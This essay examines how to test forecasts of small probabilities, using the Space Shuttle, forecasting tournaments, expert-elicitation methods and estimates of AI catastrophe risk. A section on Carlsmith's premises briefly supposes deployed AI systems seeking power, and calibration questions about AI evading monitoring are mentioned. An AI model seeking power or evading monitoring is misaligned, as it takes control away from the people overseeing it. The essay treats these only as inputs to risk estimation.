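The US Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. At 95% confidence, that record put the risk of losing a crew below about 12% per flight, which was consistent with a risk of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

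The same arithmetic applies to forecasters. Someone who correctly gives 1% to each of 30 unrelated disasters has a 74% chance of seeing none of them happen, so that outcome proves very little about the forecasts' accuracy. If there were 300 such disasters and none happened, we would have good reason to think the forecasts were too high, because the chance of that would be only 5% if they were right.

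### Telling 1% from 10%

The dispute is usually between two estimates, such as 1% and 10%. A single case in which the event doesn't happen favours 1% only slightly, as a decade without catastrophe does, but 32 such cases in a row would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 1%. Even if 1% is right, the event will occasionally happen, and each occurrence shifts the odds tenfold back towards 10%.

We can allow for this by using the average evidence per case, measured in natural logarithms. If the true probability is *a* and the rival estimate is *b*, the average is *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). This also equals the rival's expected log penalty minus that of a forecaster who reports *a*. For a true probability of 1% and a rival estimate of 10%, the average is 0.0713. Odds of 20 to 1 require total evidence of ln 20, or about 3.0, and dividing that by 0.0713 gives 42 cases.

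| True probability | Rival estimate | Cases needed for expected evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 42 |
| 10% | 1% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 445 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 213 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | about 450,000 |

These are averages, and any run of 42 cases could turn out differently. If 1% is right, there is a 66% chance that no events happen, which gives odds of 55 to 1 in favour of the 1% estimate. There is a 28% chance of exactly one event, which gives odds of only 5 to 1. In the remaining 7% or so of runs, two or more events happen and the evidence favours the wrong estimate.

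The cases also have to be independent. Forty-two forecasts about different banks failing in the same year are not, because a financial crisis can bring down many banks at once. If the correlation between any two outcomes is just 0.1, 42 cases give about as precise an estimate of the frequency as eight independent ones would.

The table also assumes that one of the two estimates is exactly right. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter test without this assumption. The test checks whether the data clearly show which of two forecasts is closer to the true probability, and it allows "can't tell" as a result. With forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% and 10,000 cases, this is the usual result. When the true probability is 0.1%, the test picks that forecast only 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the log score.

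Judging forecasts of ordinary events also takes a large sample. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, Niall MacKay (2025) considers a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points on events with a true probability of 50%. After 100 questions, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities, and after 400 the chance is 2%. MacKay won his department's football forecasting tournament in 2010 with a Brier score 0.002 better than the runner-up's. His rule of thumb is that a convincing win needs a margin of about 0.02, and he concludes that he probably got lucky.

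### Two forecasters who differ only on rare events

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could have a good overall record and still wildly exaggerate small risks without anyone ever noticing. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F reports every probability truthfully. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G forecasts 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

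F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor find that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of a better average score.

Both figures come from comparing a very small difference in skill with a lot of luck. G's floor is ε, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. G's expected log penalty on those events is higher than F's by about ε/4 on average. The average gap over all events is therefore about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

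The log penalty on a single event has a variance of 0.25 here, mostly because even someone who knows every probability can't know which events will happen. If each forecaster makes *N* forecasts, the difference between their average penalties has a variance of 2 × 0.25/*N*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected gap is 1.645 times that difference's standard deviation. Solving for *N* gives 21.6/ε⁴, or about 2 billion forecasts each.

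Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million forecasts is 1/ε⁴ without the constant, so it is too low for the experiment they describe. For the Brier score, the gap is ε³/3 and the variance is about 0.039, so the experiment would need roughly 2 trillion forecasts.

F and G are easier to compare if they forecast the same events. If they forecast different ones, most of the difference in their scores comes from the events, just as most of the difference between two students' marks comes from the papers when they sit different exams. On a shared set of events, F and G give identical forecasts for 99% of them, so the luck on those cancels and only the events below 1% can make their scores differ.

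The calculation can be redone using the formula that Serafini and colleagues give for the variance of a score difference on a shared question. For an event with true probability *p* below ε, the variance is approximately *p* (ln(*p*/ε))². Its average over values of *p* from 0 to ε is ε/4, which is also the average gap in expected penalty. Over all questions, the gap and the variance are both ε²/4. A 95% chance therefore requires *N* = 1.645² × 4/ε², or 10.8/ε². With a floor of 1%, this is about 110,000 questions.

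If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, F and G differ on all of them, and about 1,100 questions (10.8/ε) are enough. The same steps for the Brier score give 8.1/ε² and 8.1/ε.

| Score | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier | 2 trillion | 81,000 | 810 |

The figures for shared questions are slightly too low because they assume the total score difference follows a bell curve. Serafini and colleagues warn that such approximations are unreliable for small probabilities, and only five or six of the 1,100 events here would be expected to happen. Without that assumption, F has about a 93% chance of being ahead on the log score after 1,100 such questions. Reaching 95% takes about 1,400 questions, or 140,000 if they cover the whole range of probabilities.

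The other assumptions make the comparison easier than it would be in real life. The outcomes are independent, F knows every probability exactly, and G's only fault is the floor. Real forecasters make many other mistakes, which would add noise. Somebody would also have to write over a thousand questions about unlikely events without knowing in advance exactly how unlikely each one is.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks (the risks of very improbable events) is "simply empirically undetectable". Detecting it in a general score is very hard, because the 110,000 questions needed would take one person thirty years at ten a day. But a team of forecasters could get through a set of questions chosen for the purpose, which would make the overestimation much easier to detect.

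G's overestimation is also mild, since the events G puts at 1% have an average true probability of 0.5%. The worry about AI forecasts is that they may be too high by orders of magnitude, and errors of that size show up sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who puts existential risk from AI at 1% with another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the first forecaster habitually gives 1% to one-in-a-million events. After about 300 such forecasts had resolved, almost certainly without a single event, the rule of three would reveal the habit without any need for a second forecaster.

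A forecasting record can't distinguish between two tiny estimates, as the last row of the table of cases shows. It also can't show by itself whether someone's accuracy on 1% questions about volcanoes or elections carries over to AI. The first limit matters less for AI because the dispute is largely between estimates of around 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and a few hundred resolved questions can test how a person uses those numbers on other subjects.

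### Penalties for guessing too high or too low

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to overestimate rare events. Overestimating barely worsens a forecaster's score, whereas a forecast of 0% risks the log score's infinite penalty. They conclude that it is rational for someone unsure of a small probability to report the higher end of their range.

Among forecasts that are too low, only a forecast of exactly zero can receive an infinite log penalty. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 10% adds an expected 0.071 to the log penalty per question. A forecast of 0.1% is wrong by the same factor but adds only 0.014. A forecast would have to be more than 3,000 times too low, at about 1 in 340,000, to do as badly on average as the 10% forecast.

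A short record is more likely to miss an underestimate than an overestimate. When the true probability is 1%, it takes 42 cases on average to find good evidence against an estimate of 10%, but 213 to find it against an estimate of 0.1%. Underestimates take more cases to detect because the evidence against them comes almost entirely from the rare occasions when the event happens. Over 50 questions with a true probability of 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of the events happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than one who correctly said 1%.

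Serafini and colleagues point out that under the Brier score, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, someone who calls the event impossible can expect a better score than someone who says 1 in 400. *The problem with the Brier score* treats this as a serious defect, because most people would think 1 in 400 a decent attempt and "impossible" a failure. The log score reverses that ranking, which makes it the better choice where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

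Neither score rewards exaggeration. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a forecaster with a range of possible probabilities in mind does best by reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report 5.05%. That is about fifty times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration because it is the person's actual credence.

### The Space Shuttle

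Few public disputes about a small probability have ended as clearly as the one over the Space Shuttle's reliability. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. He noted that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

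The Shuttle flew until 2011, with 133 successful missions and two losses, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% if the risk on every flight was 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely with the engineers' figure as with the managers'.

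Counting Challenger is questionable because Feynman would not have been collecting estimates without that accident. But the 110 later flights support the same conclusion without it. The chance of at least one loss among them was 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 0.11% if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA had also redesigned the boosters by then to make them safer.

The actual risk changed over the course of the program. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's risk model to estimate in hindsight how dangerous the Shuttle had been at various dates. The danger barely changed over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after accidents had revealed what was wrong, by almost a factor of ten in all. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports the result for the first flight as about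 1 in 12. By that figure, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of about eight for the earliest flights, while the managers' was too low by a factor of thousands.

Nobody involved had a calibration record on Space Shuttle losses, but an outsider who asked for reasons before the accident could have worked out which figure to trust. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

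The low figures were poorly supported even inside NASA. Jones describes an earlier study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. NASA set that finding aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment".

This is another counterexample to the track-record requirement, since people could judge between estimates a thousand times apart without a calibration record. It is less helpful to anyone defending a bare p(doom), because the engineers had thousands of rocket flights to compare with, as well as test data and damaged seals from previous missions. AI researchers have nothing as close to the event they are forecasting. Experienced engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at the company that made the Shuttle's main engines put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and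 an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 more reasonable.

People remember the Shuttle estimates because the Shuttle blew up, so they also don't show that worried insiders are generally right. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasters only by the disasters is misleading. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast of a quantity with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the extremist forecast's mean squared error was about ten times as large. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, its error was lower than the best forecast's, at 1.61 against 2.12.

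Forecasters who know people will judge them this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters get credit if the disaster they predicted happens, but nobody checks the forecast if it doesn't. A fair test of worried insiders would have to include all the warnings that no disaster followed.

During the Apollo programme, Jones reports, an official NASA analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and by another estimate, 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely. Three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad, but Apollo lost nobody in space. NASA's leaders had stopped the risk analysis because they feared such numbers would do irreparable harm, and Apollo's success seemed to prove them right.

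Jones, by contrast, thinks Apollo succeeded because the engineers knew how dangerous it was and went to extraordinary lengths to make it safer. If so, the outcome shows little about whether the analysts' estimate was reasonable at the time, since the spacecraft that flew was safer than the one they had assessed.

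## Do good records on resolved questions show whose risk estimate to believe?

Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, but many of the people who estimate the risk have also forecast elections, energy prices or AI test scores. A proxy record is their record on these resolved questions, used as evidence of skill on questions that can't be resolved. It is useful only if skill on the resolved questions carries over to the unresolvable ones.

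### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest for 169 people. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, many of them in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The contest had 172 questions, some resolving within two years and others not until 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on the short-term questions correlated with any particular view on the long-term ones.

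The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and in the last stage they could read another team's arguments. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that would resolve too far in the future to score, the organisers tested how well participants predicted each other's answers.

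The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general.

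Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling because people who share evidence and weigh it carefully should end up closer together. They suggest that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and that this was easier on distant questions because embarrassing feedback was further away. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

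The format may be partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject before they came. Another said they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed people's minds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### The first 38 outcomes

Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts on questions in the experts' own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

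Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants could not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

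The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Predicting no change usually scores well in quiet times, as Nuño Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, but it fails when a catastrophe comes.

AI progress did not follow the trend most participants expected. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

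| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Olympiad result alone multiplies the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this probably explains most of each result, so the true figure is likely much nearer 4 than 65.

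The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts might therefore reflect experts' general optimism about technology in their own field as much as an understanding of AI.

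### What the missing correlation rules out

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so participants who had forecast well were, on the whole, about as worried as those who had forecast badly.

The superforecasters weren't more accurate than the experts in this tournament. This removes a popular reason for preferring the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI, their reputation for greater accuracy. The results also don't support dismissing worried people as poor forecasters, or concluding that the experts' better results on AI have vindicated their fears.

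A weak relationship could still exist, because luck greatly affects scores on so few questions. Over 38 questions, MacKay's forecaster who was always off by ten percentage points would have about a 30% chance of beating a perfect rival. The tournament's questions were also related to one another, so they provided less evidence than 38 independent ones would have.

With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.15. Noise widens this range, because the measured correlation equals the correlation with real skill multiplied by the square root of the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If that share were a quarter, the square root would be a half, and the correlation between skill and pessimism could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. At 0.3, about 60% of the more skilled half of the participants would be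 in the more worried half, and at −0.3, about 60% of them would be in the less worried half. The data are compatible with both possibilities, but they make a very strong relationship unlikely.

More questions of the same kind might not show whose risk estimate to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, despite disagreeing strongly about existential risk. If both groups make the same forecasts, they get the same scores, regardless of which group is right about extinction.

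Some of the questions due in 2030 should do better. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

Even a perfect set of near-term questions would leave a lot to assume. If a superforecaster who has predicted politics well six months ahead puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, trusting that estimate because of the record means assuming that the same skill extends to forecasts decades ahead, to technology, and to the harm AI will do as well as the tasks it can perform. The evidence for these three assumptions differs a lot.

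### From months to decades

Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, mostly asked about events one to six months away. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on longer horizons in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He notes that the project's superforecasters were about as good at picking the likelier outcome 375 days before a question closed as at 125 days. Ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at 375 days. That is encouraging for superforecasters, but a one-year horizon is much shorter than that of a forecast about 2100.

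Muehlhauser learned less than he had hoped from old predictions about the distant future, because most were too vague to score, came without probabilities or had no simple baseline to compare them with. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected automation to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a computer that beats the world chess champion would count.

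The best evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected from a few specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 and scored once the outcomes were known. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses their forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants in both years estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Those in 1997 also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

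Experts on nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Expertise on borders made no significant difference, with scores of 0.097 for the experts and 0.092 for everyone else. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

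So some forecasting skill can last for 25 years, at least on a subject where experts know what drives events. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI changes faster. The samples were also tiny, with four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Participants could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could distinguish 1% from 0.1%, the kind of difference that matters in the dispute about AI.

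Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war, which is closer to an AI catastrophe than a border dispute is. On average, the proliferation experts gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the experts scored better. But the experts' average implied an 89% chance of no war and the others' implied 82%, so the outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the experts by only 1.09.

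One war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average log penalty of 3.21 over the 10-year and 25-year questions and the others 2.63. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale, because top forecasters will score worse than the public whenever they give a disaster a lower probability and it happens. The experts' better record is also little help in judging longer-run forecasts, because the two groups gave almost the same probability for the century as a whole, 40% and 42%.

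### From politics to technology

Superforecasters qualify mainly by predicting politics, economics and world events. Later results look much the same as their underestimates in the 2022 tournament, which on their own could have been bad luck. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares various people's expectations, including Todd's own forecasts as a LEAP panel member, with what happened.

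| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
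| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an unsolved problem like those with a Millennium Prize in about 2054 (median) | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

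Todd traces many of his own errors to one question that was open in early 2025, whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or fall back to the older trend. He often guessed halfway between the two. That guess would make a forecaster wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, when expecting the faster trend to continue would have made them right about all three. A long list of correct predictions may therefore contain little more evidence than one, so company leaders' correct predictions may not show that they are the best people to ask about AI in general.

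Forecasters' tendencies can also change. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. This was just short of both medians but suggested that they might prove too low. Superforecasters also no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. A reader who used the 2022 results to correct for superforecasters' caution would have been correcting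 for a difference between the groups that no longer existed.

Even forecasters with the best records in politics disagree about what to expect from AI, so those records don't settle the question. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, the team whose record Alexander praised, and writes that its members expect more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. He also suggests that forecasters who have absorbed the advice "Things will change more slowly than you think," which is useful for the next few months, may apply it to AI or to the next few decades without noticing.

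Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work almost everywhere else seem to break down. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is anything to explain. A single miss like this is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Luck is a less plausible explanation for forecasters underestimating AI every year, though the yearly misses aren't independent if one persistent trend caused them.

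AI forecasting systems show the same weakness despite an otherwise strong record. ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares them with superforecasters on questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of these systems, made by the company Cassi AI, were as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time.

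Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although teams usually do better. The market questions raise a different doubt, because forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, including the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system, had clearly beaten that price. On those questions, a machine could match a superforecaster by copying the market.

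Results from other contests make parity between AI and the best human forecasters more plausible. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) abandoned his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He changed his mind after AI systems took five of the top ten places, including first, in an unfinished Metaculus forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, and he cautions that these results come from a less demanding test than a direct contest. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

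AI forecasters could make small probabilities easier to test. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1% takes about 1,400 questions about unlikely events, which a machine could answer quickly, though people would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes. But a good record on those questions would show skill only on ordinary rare events, and existing AI forecasters have underestimated AI, as everyone else has.

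AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Some of the most important estimates of AI risk are conditional, such as Christiano's figure of near 50% if companies take no proactive steps.

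### Test questions from the expert's own field

One response to these problems is to test experts on the subject they will judge. The engineer and mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model for this purpose, and analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works.

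Analysts ask each expert the questions of interest, which nobody can answer from existing data, along with perhaps ten calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts know them or soon will. In a study of food poisoning, one calibration question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

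For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Analysts then calculate two scores from the calibration questions:

- *Statistical accuracy* is the probability of results at least as bad as the expert's if the expert's stated uncertainty were right. If seven out of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000.
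- *Informativeness* is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. It stops people from doing well just by giving ranges so wide that they can't miss.

Analysts multiply the two scores to set each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions that nobody can yet answer.

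Experts differ widely in performance. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether such differences were luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If performance were luck, shuffling would make little difference. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain, so some experts were consistently better than others.

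Cooke and colleagues also tested the weights on questions not used to set them. They set the weights using 80% of a study's calibration questions, scored them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted average had a better combined score than a simple average in 42 of 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of a result that good would be less than 1 in 5 million. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as the simple average did slightly better on statistical accuracy alone, at 0.54 against 0.43.

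The results from Cooke's method support the use of proxy records much more strongly than the 2022 tournament did. The two results are compatible because Cooke's method compares individuals within one field, while the tournament compared people's scores on a mixture of subjects with their opinions about extinction. Skill seems to carry over well between similar questions.

But cross-validation only shows that accuracy on some calibration questions predicts accuracy on others. Analysts rarely get to observe the quantities they care about, which is why they need experts. In a study of food poisoning, the untested step is from one fact about contaminated food to another. A panel on AI catastrophe could answer calibration questions about benchmark scores, security incidents or how often AI systems evade monitoring, but its members would still have to extrapolate from those answers to humanity's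 permanent loss of control.

### From capability to harm

A forecaster who had predicted every benchmark score correctly since 2022 would deserve a good deal of trust about what AI systems will be able to do in 2028. But an estimate of the risk of catastrophe also depends on whether developers can control those systems and what happens if they can't.

Only the first two of Carlsmith's six premises, whether people can build systems with the prerequisites for power-seeking and whether they have reason to, depend mainly on capability and demand. Setting both to 100% gives an estimate of about 10%. A sceptic could agree completely about capability but give 10% to controllable systems being much harder to build than uncontrolled ones, 30% to deployed systems then seeking power and doing great damage, and 10% to humanity permanently losing power as a result. With Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise,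 the sceptic's total is about 0.3%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 35, and no benchmark score could show which is better.

The LEAP panel's figures suggest a similar limit. Assuming rapid progress only doubles its experts' median probability of a global catastrophe by 2100. A reader who is convinced by the record of the past few years that progress will be rapid, but otherwise trusts the panel, should therefore double the estimate too. That change is substantial, but small compared with the disagreement between individuals. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between the 2022 tournament and LEAP, the experts who were worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

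Some forecasters have already predicted AI's effects on the world correctly despite misjudging what AI could do. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Many of the same people had badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. Someone who had predicted those scores accurately, but inferred economic upheaval directly from them, would have been wrong about the economy.

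Records on AI progress count against some low estimates of catastrophe. A person might have given a tiny probability in 2022 because they thought AI would remain far below human ability for most of the century. Events since then have badly weakened that reason, so that person should raise the estimate unless they have another. If the same tiny probability came from confidence that people would keep control of very capable systems, faster progress on benchmarks gives much less reason to revise it. Readers need to know a forecaster's reasoning to use the record, because the same number can come from either view.

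## Can an estimate that never resolves be tested in other ways?

An estimate of extinction risk can fail a test long before 2100. For example, someone who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance and extinction from any cause a 5% chance has made a mistake. Few tests are as decisive, but several can raise or lower confidence in an estimate that never resolves.

### Predicting the other forecasters

People forecast more carefully when they are paid for accuracy, but nobody could collect a payment for correctly predicting extinction. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts instead. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

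If everyone on the other team is trying to find the right answer, the best guess at their forecast is usually one's own best guess at the truth. But a group could settle on an answer that takes no research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do the research and arrive at 500 million, or all write zero without thinking. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, writing zero no longer wins, and the other two have to do the research too.

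In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things like oil prices, COVID cases and the weather for the end of that month. One randomly chosen group could win $100 for being accurate, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The matching group did about as well as the accuracy group, with a median score of −0.52 against −0.53, where lower is better. The lottery group scored −0.34. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which also scored the high and low ends of their forecasts.

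The experiment shows that the payments can make people try, but a second study shows that they don't guarantee accurate forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved that year had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

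Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasts on both teams are three percentage points too high, the error doesn't change the distance between any one of them and the other team's median. Karger and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method rewards honest forecasts, but they assume that each person's information is centred on the truth, which is disputed for AI catastrophe.

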